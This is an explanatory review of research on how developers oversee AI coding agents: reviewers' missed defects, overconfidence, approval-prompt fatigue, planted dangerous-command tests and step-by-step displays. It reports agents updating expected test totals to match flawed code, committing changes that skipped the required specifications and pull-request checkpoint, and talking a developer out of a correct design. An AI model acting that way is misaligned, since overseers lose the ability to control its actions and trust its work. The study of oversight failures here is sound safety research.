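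The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which are the closest to what a reviewer does. People with the assistant finished slightly sooner on average, but that difference could be chance. People without it ran into more errors and had to resolve them, which may partly explain their higher scores.

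Results also varied with how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the coding entirely tended to score poorly. Those who asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it had produced, did much better. This fits the idea that passive processing causes the poor scores. However, participants chose how to work, and the ones who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able. Each group also had only a few people.

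The study shows that people can finish a task with AI but learn less about it. It doesn't show that experienced developers lose what they already know, which would take months to test, and the quiz came too soon to measure long-term memory. The assistant was also a chat tool that people consulted as they worked, whereas a coding agent leaves its user with less to do. The effect on learning could therefore be larger with an agent, but the study didn't test this.

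Even a modest loss would matter for review, because reviewers need knowledge to notice that something is missing. Developers who have only approved an agent's changes to the shop's refund code may not think of partial refunds, as someone who had worked on the code probably would. How often programmers catch such errors also depends on much besides their training.

### How far a cockpit resembles a code review

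The most obvious difference is time. Endsley's talk described a crash near Cali, in Colombia. The crew of a Boeing 757 meant to fly to a beacon called Rozo, marked R on their map. They entered R into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice, then spent several minutes trying to understand what had happened while the aircraft kept descending among mountains.

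A developer puzzled by an agent's change can stop the agent, leave the files as they are, and reread the change later, losing only time. Bainbridge considered having this time decisive, arguing that manual shutdown is workable where an operator can leave the process for several minutes while working out what is wrong, and that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". The experiments that measured slow recovery, including the one by Endsley and Kiris, therefore probably overstate the danger for code review.

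Some of a reviewer's work is still urgent, such as stopping an agent before it does something irreversible, or fixing a night-time outage of the shop caused by code that nobody on the team wrote. Pausing also takes a lot of time when there are many changes to review. If a developer needed the same 15 to 30 minutes as Bainbridge's operators to get a feel for each change, six changes a day would take an hour and a half to three hours, not counting the time spent judging them. A reviewer in a hurry will skip that step, and so will face some of the time pressure that software work was supposed to avoid.

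A silent defect can be harder for a reviewer to notice than a wrong turn is for a pilot. A crew will eventually see signs that the aircraft has turned the wrong way, as the Cali crew did, but a silent defect may show no sign for months. Unlimited time to respond is of little use to a reviewer who doesn't know there is a problem.

The crash also illustrates a problem with what displays leave out, separate from the problem of speed. According to Endsley, the flight computer clearly showed the crew's route on the map, but not the terrain or the aircraft's height relative to it. The crew corrected the route, which they could see, and kept descending. They knew their altitude, but nothing indicates that they knew how close the ground was. An action list has a similar gap for partial refunds.

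The cockpit research is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a reviewer must react, but it is more useful for predicting what they are likely to misunderstand. A developer who uses the extra time to work through the code can regain their understanding of a change, but the time can't make up for knowledge they never had.

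## How well do programmers catch errors in an agent's code?

Programmers with no time limit still miss most silent defects, at least in the laboratory. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people built small Python functions with a coding agent that sometimes got them wrong. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects they met (39%), and were usually confident in code that still contained one. Most of those who missed a defect had checked the code, but with checks that could not have revealed it.

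### Six small tasks, four of them faulty

The participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated their Python skills as intermediate. For each task they had a brief that listed all the requirements, an editor, an area for running the code on their own inputs, and an agent that edited the file directly. Before they could hand the function over, it had to pass a set of automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. The instructions warned that passing didn't guarantee correct code.

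Each participant did six tasks. In two, the agent's first version was correct. In another two, it contained a defect that the checks did not detect. In the last two, the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem. The tasks were split into two rounds, each with one task of each kind. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done.

The silent defects varied enormously in how often people fixed them:

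| Task | Silent defect | Fixed by | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing: total each member's charges and refunds | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Tags: merge duplicate tags, ignoring capitals | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different in the final sorting step | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Waitlist: queue members by when they joined | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
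| Equipment: report each machine's current status | Keeps the first listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Attendance: list who attended each class | Drops members who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Conflicts: merge overlapping class times in a room | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

Because the range is so wide, the 39% average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Three quarters of participants fixed the billing defect, which closely resembles the one in the online shop's sales report. But their brief told them to handle refunds, whereas nobody told the shop's agent about partial refunds. A reviewer with a complete list of requirements can check the code against each item, but real projects rarely have such a list.

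### Where the checking failed

Dissanayake and colleagues separate three meanings of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work, measured with ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to get evidence beyond the agent's output, such as rereading the brief or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect. A reviewer can do well on the first two measures and still let the defect through.

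In the billing task, for example, if a business charges a member 50 dollars and later refunds it, the total should be 0, but the agent's code gives 50. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this mistake. Testing a cancelled charge checks a real requirement, but the code passes that test. The reviewer has to think of testing a charge with an equal refund, or spot the mistake by reading the code.

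In 6 of the 71 cases, the participant relied on the automatic checks alone. In the other 65, they did more. In 23 of those, the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code, and the defect survived. In 40, the participant examined a particular risk in the requirements, and in 35 of these this produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test, for a total of 28 fixes.

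Only 6 of the 43 misses clearly fit the pattern of a reviewer who accepts the code as soon as the checks pass. In 28, the participant checked further, but either generically or for the wrong risk. In 5, they misread the evidence in front of them, and in 4, they saw the defect but didn't manage to fix it. Some of the generic checkers may have been complacent and settled for the easiest check, while others probably didn't know what to test.

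Skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. One participant noticed that the supplied example for the tags task never mixed capital and lowercase letters, tried an input that did, and saw the code fail. Another had the agent write tests and then ran them. Agent-written tests can work, but only if the person understands what they leave out. Wang and colleagues' warning about tests and code from the same system also applies here.

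This makes step-by-step views harder to justify. The experiment didn't vary the display, so it can't show whether such a view would have helped. But most unsuccessful reviewers didn't think of a test that would reveal the error, and a record of the agent's actions doesn't provide one. The tags task might be an exception. The code first merges the tags correctly and then undoes the merge while sorting, so a view that showed the list after each stage could make the error visible.

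### Confidence is a poor guide to when to stop

Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second). Reviewers who stop checking once they feel confident enough would therefore stop at about the same point whether or not a defect remained in the code.

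People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for defects they missed. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. However, they gave the ratings after the task, so finding a bug could itself have raised them. The ratings were also only useful for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because people who generally rated themselves high didn't check more than people who rated themselves low.

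Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of that gap must be time spent repairing and retesting the code. The tasks that took longest also did not have the best results. People spent 8.7 minutes on the conflicts task, which one person in twelve got right, and 6.1 minutes on billing. Requiring every review to last ten minutes would probably achieve less than the averages suggest.

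Successful reviewers also spent more of their time not typing than unsuccessful ones (62% against 43%), presumably reading or thinking. A company therefore couldn't judge its reviewers well by how much they clicked and typed. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish good reviews from bad ones either.

People are similarly overconfident when they judge a single line of code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. Each participant judged whether AI-written assertions matched the ten short functions they accompanied. Half of the assertions were wrong.

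The programmers caught only 49% of the incorrect assertions (the hit rate) and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones (the false-alarm rate). They judged about 38% of all the assertions incorrect, when half were. Their confidence stayed around 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they judged it correctly.

The hardest example involved a function that returns the items two lists share, each listed once. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the faulty assertion requires two 1s. Only 10% of the people who saw the assertion noticed the error. Across the experiment, people who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, and people who accepted one took 97.

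Some items came with an AI-written comment explaining the assertion in English. Comments didn't improve accuracy, even when they were exactly right. When a comment left out a condition, people were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99). The refund agent's note about its own fix could mislead reviewers in the same way, because it is correct but incomplete.

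Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may be biased towards accepting AI-written code, or that proving a statement wrong may be harder than confirming it. The experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison, so it can't separate these explanations. The assertions were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, and newer ones may make fewer but subtler mistakes.

Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each, and their reasoning may help explain the generic checks in the agent experiment. In 18 of the 29 cases where someone judged an assertion wrong, they worked through an input that would break it. In 14 of those 18, they did so to confirm an existing suspicion. If people mostly look for a counterexample after noticing something odd, they will rarely try the input that would expose an error in code that looks right.

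Self-reports from outside the laboratory support the same conclusion. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts by researchers of how they had used AI on a programming task. The researchers' confidence in their checking was associated mainly with their confidence in the tool and in themselves, and not with the kinds of checks they described.

### Do failures make people look harder?

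Participants in the agent experiment fixed more silent defects after seeing their first results, rising from 10 of 36 (27.8%) in the first round to 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. The share who did an extra check stayed about the same (about 92% in the first round and 91% in the second). The share who examined a relevant risk rose from 50% to 63%, and the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. After allowing for differences between tasks, only the gains in recognising and fixing defects were statistically clear.

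Everyone saw their results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. Participants may also have learned about the experiment itself, since one said that failing a task had suggested there "might be a trap in the questions". At work, developers rarely learn about a silent defect within an hour. Average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so people got better at finding defects but not much better at knowing when they had missed one.

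Participants fixed roughly two in five silent defects whether or not a visible failure had come earlier in the round. But they fixed 12 of 24 when the silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, and only 1 of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. Taken at face value, these results mean that a visible failure makes people suspicious and a single success reassures them.

Those 11 cases came from only six people, several of whom could by chance have been weak programmers. Two more successes would have raised the result from 9% to 27%. When the researchers randomly regrouped the participants, a gap this large appeared 4.6% of the time, just under the usual 5% limit. They found this pattern after a simpler before-and-after comparison had shown nothing, and splitting data further makes a chance result more likely. However, the gap remained after they accounted for task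 difficulty.

Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right. It fits the flight-simulator finding that people monitor better when a machine's reliability varies. It also fits the researchers' earlier interviews with 12 AI users, one of whom said that discovering an invented citation "snapped me out of it". Even if the effect is real, it will give little protection against a good agent's errors, because nearly every review will follow a success.

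### What happens when defects are rarer?

Four of the six tasks began with faulty code, and two had a silent defect. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so participants were probably better at finding these frequent defects than they would be with a reliable agent. The visible failures and the feedback also gave them reason to suspect the code, and wearing glasses that recorded their gaze may have made them more attentive.

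Other features of the experiment, however, may make 39% too low. The tasks had no real consequences, and one participant admitted putting in less effort for that reason. Developers often know the code they review, but these participants had never seen it before. The researchers had also designed the defects to get past the checks. An expert reviewing a risky change to familiar code might well do better than 39%. For routine reviews of an agent that is nearly always right, 39% is more likely to be too high.

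A more realistic experiment would take a lot of time. If only one task in 20 had a silent defect, researchers would need 1,420 tasks to collect 71 cases. With 36 participants and about eight minutes per task, each participant would have to work for more than five hours.

False alarms are also more of a problem when defects are rare. Suppose programmers judged 1,000 assertions, 50 of them wrong, with the same hit and false-alarm rates as in Kaufman and Murali's experiment. They would flag about 25 of the wrong assertions and 248 of the correct ones, so only 9% of their objections would be justified, compared with 65% when half the assertions are wrong. A reviewer whose objections nearly always turn out to be mistaken has good reason to raise fewer, and will then catch fewer real errors.

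Dissanayake and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for the tasks where the agent's code was correct, so it's unclear whether participants improved in the second round because they became better at telling good code from bad or because they became more suspicious of all of it. Being more suspicious of all code would waste a lot of time with an agent that seldom errs.

### The effort of checking

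Reviewers may not notice how much effort checking takes. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 60 participants and three Python tasks. According to the CHI 2026 map's review of their paper, *When Help Hurts*, they compared in-editor suggestions, a chat assistant, structured prompting, and no AI. The three AI versions used the same language model, so differences between them came from the interface.

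AI help reduced workload, sped people up and made their code more correct. But stress and fatigue grew from task to task, and the researchers linked part of this growth to what they call verification load. They calculated it from observable signs of checking and repair: failures, the time before the code first compiled, how much code people rewrote, pauses, and switches. The review gives no effect sizes, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to a high or low verification load, so difficult tasks could have caused both more failures and more fatigue. The participants used assistants that respond to requests, and reviewing an agent's finished work might be more or less tiring.

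White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, measured mental effort more directly. Twenty computer science students read short pieces of Java code, with a chatbot available for half of the pieces. As they read, they pressed a button whenever a small motor on their arm or shoulder buzzed, which happened every few seconds. Slower presses indicate that the reading is taking more attention. Reactions were 11.2% slower with the chatbot, but the students rated their workload the same with and without it. In a quiz afterwards, when the chatbot was no longer available, reactions were still 6.9% slower for code they had read with its help.

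The chatbot didn't improve their understanding either, although the quiz was too easy to reveal much of a benefit. Many of the students rarely or never used such tools, so part of the extra effort may have come from using an unfamiliar one. Still, if people can't feel the effort, they can't easily judge when they are too tired to review well. Tired reviewers might check less, but field data doesn't yet link such a decline to agents. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) found that reviews had become faster and less detailed in repositories without agents too.

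Designers who try to reduce verification load should be careful which parts they remove. Fan and colleagues count pauses as part of the burden, but people in the agent experiment who found silent defects spent more time not typing. A display that eliminated those pauses could make reviewing more pleasant but less effective. It would be better to cut the time people spend hunting through files, so they have more time to think about what might be wrong.

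### Four engineers and a running agent

A live display can only help if people read it. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed four software engineers at a company in the Philippines, with less than a year to more than ten years of experience. Each used Cline, a coding agent that proposes a plan, then writes and runs the code, producing a stream of text as it works. They had to use it to write a script that found a particular Excel file and copied data from it into a new one.

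All four participants were attentive during planning, and three read the plan closely. While Cline carried it out, two of them looked away from the laptop until it produced results or asked a question. One said, "I'm not reading all of that". When the new Excel file looked right, they accepted the script without further changes. In a survey right afterwards, none could correctly say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did.

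Four people doing one task can't show how common this behaviour is. The study had no planted defects, so it didn't measure how often programmers catch them, and a person can review a script well without remembering how many functions it has. Checking only the output may even be sensible for a small script whose result is easy to inspect. One engineer did notice that the output was inconsistent and gave Cline clearer instructions until it was right. But code that produces a correct-looking Excel file could still fail on the next folder.

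Catalan and colleagues attribute the loss of attention to the amount of text and suggest flowcharts or spoken explanations instead, but they tested neither. The engineers may have looked away less because of the format than because they had nothing to do until the agent finished.

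## At work, do developers watch, approve or skim?

Developers rarely watch agents closely at work either, according to the most detailed interviews so far. They put their effort into planning the task and judging the result, and they approve nearly everything the agent asks to do in between. Two analyses of the same public data disagree about whether developers become more lenient as they get used to agents.

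### Before, during and after the run

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Most were experienced programmers who used agents every day. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers described four kinds of oversight. A priori control means setting limits before handing over a task, for example by listing things the agent must never delete. Co-planning means agreeing on a plan with the agent, often after splitting the job into small pieces. The other two are real-time monitoring during the run and post hoc review of the result.

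Interviewees rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who looked at reasoning or action logs only skimmed them. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that agents don't get back on track after a correction, so catching a mistake midway still meant stopping the agent, rewriting the request and starting again.

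Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that people skipped the live view because they gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were fairly easy to check at the end. If so, they lost little by not watching. But agents can now do much longer jobs, and a developer who still doesn't watch will have a much bigger diff to review at the end.

A year later, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, and only 20% said they logged or audited its actions. Tasks may have become long enough to be worth watching, but someone who glances at the screen every few minutes could also truthfully say they watch the output.

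The most common reasons developers gave for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% named a risky command. Developers can often see that an agent is going wrong without following every step, so a glance may be enough for much of this work, though not for partial refunds.

### What stands in for a full review

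The interviewees also used rules of thumb to judge finished work without examining all of it. Some judged the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. One said that what the agent did between the plan and the result didn't matter. At the online shop, this reviewer would approve the flawed plan to exclude refunded orders, and the agent would carry it out as written.

Other developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Several recognised that this depends on how good the tests are, and one argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests were guaranteed to be good. That may be true, but someone would still have to think of the cases to test, such as a partial refund.

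Of these habits, skimming matters most for step-by-step views. One developer said the agent alternated between explaining and acting, which made it easy to see that each action matched its explanation. This check can catch an agent that does something other than what it announced, but not one that acts consistently on a mistaken idea. The refund agent, for example, mistakenly wrote that the expected totals were out of date and then updated them, so its actions matched its explanation. Another developer asked agents to diagram how data moved through large changes, to check that the main parts were present and properly connected.

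Developers also tended to trust the agent when working with something unfamiliar. One read every line of a feature written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, and then shipped it. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," they said. This would count as a thorough review if measured only by how much code the developer read. Another developer gave two agents the same request and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents don't make the same mistake.

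Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these habits necessary adaptations to having too much to check, and some of the behaviour they found looks sensible. One interviewee read and approved every line of code that other people's systems depended on, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes, so both matched their effort to the stakes. Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar language is harder to defend, because people then rely on it most where they are least able to notice its errors.

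### How approval prompts could train people to accept

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and later put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Repeated prompts could plausibly train people to accept. Approving lets the work continue at once and almost never has a visible bad result, while refusing takes time. After a few hundred prompts, a developer may approve a command without reading it. A harmful approval does little to break the habit if the damage only shows up a week later. Gomes and McPeak, writing for Cursor, another maker of coding agents, also say in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts, but they give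 no measurement.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that anyone has stopped reading. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only dangerous requests will approve 99.9% of them. Users who approve 97% refuse 30 in 1,000, far more than that reviewer would. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, and interprets the difference as a sign that users look at plans more closely. They probably do, but people can also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different one, and they are less likely to have a preference about a command that lists the files in a folder.

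Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

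This rate is even lower than the 39% of silent defects that programmers fixed in the laboratory, although a dangerous command should be easier to recognise than a subtle mistake in code. Most of these testers probably weren't reading the prompts, whereas many of the programmers who missed defects had run checks that couldn't reveal them. Part of the decline within sessions may come from differences between testers, because people who always click quickly will get through more prompts. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers at work may do better. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly prompts work.

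Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions as closely. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about seven types of action, such as reading secret files or contacting outside services, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. These results give no sign that awareness prevents careless approval, though it presumably doesn't cause it. This fits the older finding that instructions alone don't prevent automation bias. Developers who inspected diffs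 did approve several sensitive types of action more carefully, perhaps because they are more careful in general.

### When it makes sense to turn the prompts off

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a developer who reads a prompt carefully catches 90% of dangerous ones. If reading takes five seconds, it saves time overall when a dangerous command would cause, on average, more than about an hour and a half of lost work. But a prompt also interrupts the developer's other work. If the reading and the interruption together take a minute, the loss has to exceed about 18 hours. A developer could reasonably read every command that touches a live database and let the agent run tests without asking.

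As of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule to let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered anything run with a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers the best evidence that people replace approval prompts with another kind of oversight. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

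Anthropic attributes the rise in interruptions to a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If experienced users were purely complacent, they would have no reason to interrupt more. The rise also fits the survey, where people mostly intervened because the agent had misunderstood them, a problem that no single approval prompt would show.

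There are less flattering explanations, though. Experienced users may give the agent longer jobs, so more can go wrong in each turn. People who got little out of the tool probably stopped before their 750th session, so the users who remain differ from those who started. Many interruptions also aren't corrections. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, it found that users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

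Interrupting is also a poor substitute for approving when an action is irreversible, such as deleting a database. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated by reading approval requests more closely or using more safeguards. They didn't test whether those developers interrupted more, so their result is compatible with Anthropic's. But it suggests that switching from approving actions to interrupting them doesn't adequately guard against destructive commands.

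### Do reviewers become more lenient over time?

The strongest evidence against growing complacency comes from Awan, who studied 669 developers in 103 software repositories before and after coding agents arrived. The study used AIDev, a collection of pull requests that agents submitted to GitHub projects, and tracked 11 measures of coding, testing and reviewing. It also followed a control group of 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity.

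Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived, but the same happened in the control repositories. Awan therefore attributes the shift to wider changes in software development, though without the controls it would look like automation complacency. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among the controls from the change among the developers with agents. For example, if approvals rose by 10 percentage points with agents and 9 without them, the estimated effect of the agents would be 1 point.

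After this comparison, the only large change left was a 76.8% increase in the length of pull request descriptions. All three measures of testing improved by smaller amounts, and coding effort stayed the same. Awan found no evidence that working with agents reduced developers' productive effort.

The control repositories make this much stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but they may not have been free of AI. Developers can privately use an AI assistant in a repository where no agent submits pull requests, and their colleagues then review the resulting code. If that became common, AI would have caused part of the wider trend, and subtracting the trend would hide that effect. AI can also easily write longer descriptions and extra tests, so these don't necessarily mean that people took more care.

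Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from AIDev. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, with 11,429 reviews in total over seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The code changes didn't get smaller, and approvals of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the period.

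Awan compares developers whose projects have agents with developers whose projects don't, while Yu and colleagues track how people treat agents' code as they see more of it. Reviewers could become more lenient towards agents even if their reviewing overall changed no more than it did in projects without agents.

Yu and colleagues think habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, explains their results better than justified trust. Their main reason is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. This is weak support, because reviewers usually write less when they approve a change than when they ask for corrections, so comments would tend to fall as approvals rose even if the code had simply improved. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, and all four main agents received updates during the year.

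The typical wait for a review after a pull request opened also grew, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues believe that reviewers had longer queues and spent less time reading, but the records contain only the total wait.

Data of this kind can't show how closely a developer reviewed a change. Suppose two developers each approve the refund fix after 12 minutes without leaving a comment. One looked through the orders table but missed the partial refunds, and the other answered email. GitHub would store identical records for both. Large datasets can show that behaviour changed, and good controls can narrow down why, but to measure attention, researchers need to know which errors were there to find. They could compare approvals with defects discovered later, or plant errors as Anthropic did with its testers.

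### An agent that went past the checkpoint

In *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce*, Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti (2026) describe how Weber, a conscientious developer, lost control of a coding agent for a day. Weber used the agent to build an exam-grading program and wrote none of the code by hand. The agent was supposed to start each feature from a written specification and a test. On the fifth day, Weber added a rule that every change had to go through a pull request, but no software enforced it.

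That same day, the agent kept proposing, editing and committing changes, many steps at a time. Only 5 of the 39 code commits had a specification from that day, and eight rounds of changes to the interface had no test. Nobody noticed these gaps at the time, though they were obvious afterwards from the commit record.

Weber and colleagues describe an "oversight inversion", in which someone has to enforce some oversight that used to happen automatically. Older tools suggested a line at a time, so the developer handled every change, but an agent that commits its own work removes that check. In the case they describe, no single step looked like a violation. The problem was what the agent had left out, which is especially hard to notice in a live view because it lists only what the agent did.

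The remedy was to stop the agent from writing to the main version of the code. Afterwards, 26 of 27 code changes included a test and 22 had a specification. Weber and colleagues call this before-and-after comparison anecdotal, since it covers one developer and the recovery had setbacks. The write barrier can make the agent stop, but it can't make anyone think hard about whether the test is any good. Weber's process didn't include line-by-line code review.

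Another episode in the same project shows that stopping to ask isn't always enough. Weber proposed moving the scoring rules into one shared place, and the agent advised against it as needless complexity. Weber was paying attention but dropped the right idea because the agent disagreed, which is a good example of automation bias. That afternoon the project gained a second way of grading, the separate copies of the rules no longer matched, and about fifteen screens showed wrong or empty results.

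### Are current designs pushing people out of the loop?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that such failures will get worse because "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's point about fading skills to people who supervise agents, and add that agents display their work in whatever form suits their own processing. They want agent makers to build in pauses for thought, and employers to provide breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI.

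Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company treats users' approvals as evidence of good work when it trains or evaluates an agent, careless approvals will reward whatever is easiest to approve, such as a confident summary. They don't show that this has happened, but Anthropic's experiment shows how little an approval can mean. If people approve 86% of dangerous commands and every safe one, an approval lowers the odds that a command was dangerous by only 14%.

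The evidence for their argument is strongest for approval prompts, where people accept almost everything and seem to get worse within a single session. A decline over 50 prompts could disappear after a night's sleep, so it isn't evidence of lasting damage to skills. The interviews also support the argument, since developers said they felt distant from code they hadn't written. But Passi co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

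The volume of work that Mitchell and colleagues warn about is also a problem. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed the same developers at one company for 28 months, through a company-wide mandate to double output. According to Weber and colleagues' summary of the results, both output and the load on reviewers doubled.

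Awan's results are evidence against the broader claim that working with agents makes people careless, but that study covered effort and habits, and skills could fade without affecting either. Critics might also say that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The rise in interruptions suggests that people are adapting at least somewhat, but mostly to agents that misunderstand the task.

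These developers are therefore only partly out of the loop. They have largely stopped watching the agent's steps during the run, but they still argue with it about its plan, and many read the diff. For the shop's report, the best time to ask about partial refunds would have been during planning, before there were any steps to watch.

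## Does drawing a data analysis step by step help people find its errors?

Developers might watch an agent's run more closely if it were easier to follow. Catalan and colleagues suggested replacing the agent's stream of text with flowcharts, which other researchers had already tried for data analysis. People liked the diagrams and felt more confident with them, but in the main early experiment they caught barely more errors than people who saw only code. A later tool helped much more, but it also tested the analysis automatically, and those tests probably account for much of the improvement.

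### How WaitGPT turns code into a diagram

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) began *WaitGPT* by interviewing eight people who used ChatGPT to analyse data. Seven rarely opened the code panel while the model was writing, and did something else until it finished. Most read the code afterwards, especially when the result was important, but found it tiring. One had so little time that they checked only the major steps and hoped there were "no other issues".

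WaitGPT shows its users a diagram that grows as a version of GPT-4 writes a Python script. The script uses Pandas, a popular library for working with tables. WaitGPT parses the script as it arrives and looks for 11 kinds of operation, such as loading a file, filtering rows, sorting them or merging two tables. Each operation becomes a box, or node, that displays its settings, such as the column and condition for a filter. Tables and results also get nodes, and lines connect the nodes in order.

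The software also runs the script one operation at a time, counting the table's rows and columns as it goes. It draws the table as a small grid that slides along the line to the next node. The grid gets shorter if the table loses rows and taller if it gains them. Users can click on a node to open the table at that point, change a setting, or ask the model about that operation alone.

Fixed rules produce the diagram from the code, so it shows what the analysis did, whereas an agent's own commentary may be wrong. But if the model writes a small custom function, the diagram shows that the function exists but not what it does. One participant asked what would happen if the model made a mistake in a setting that the diagram left out.

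### Rows that disappear and steps that never existed

Xie and colleagues illustrate the tool with an invented lecturer who wants to compare the marks of students from different backgrounds. One table describes the students and another lists their marks, so the agent has to join them by matching each student's rows. Suppose there are 200 students and the agent matches them by name. If 30 names are spelled differently in the two tables, the joined table leaves those students out and has only 170 rows. The code for the join is one ordinary line that runs without an error, but the diagram shows the grid shrinking just after a node marked "merge", a step that should have kept every student. The lecturer can then switch the join to student IDs and run it again.

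The same display should help with the discount analysis described at the beginning, in which a cleaning step removed every customer who never came back. The reviewer would still have to decide whether those customers belonged in the analysis, but they would know which step to ask about.

A step that the agent forgot leaves no such trace. Task A4 in the study was to list the ten employees who currently have the highest salaries, and the model's code failed to exclude people on leave. A correct diagram would have had a node for that filter. Every node in the faulty diagram can be accurate, and the table still has the expected ten rows, so the reviewer has to think of the missing node to find the error. Partial refunds are missing from a diagram of the shop's sales report in the same way.

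Six of the study's ten tasks had faulty code, and in four of those the code left something out. The study therefore mostly tests diagrams on the kind of error they are likely to help least with.

### Recounting WaitGPT's results

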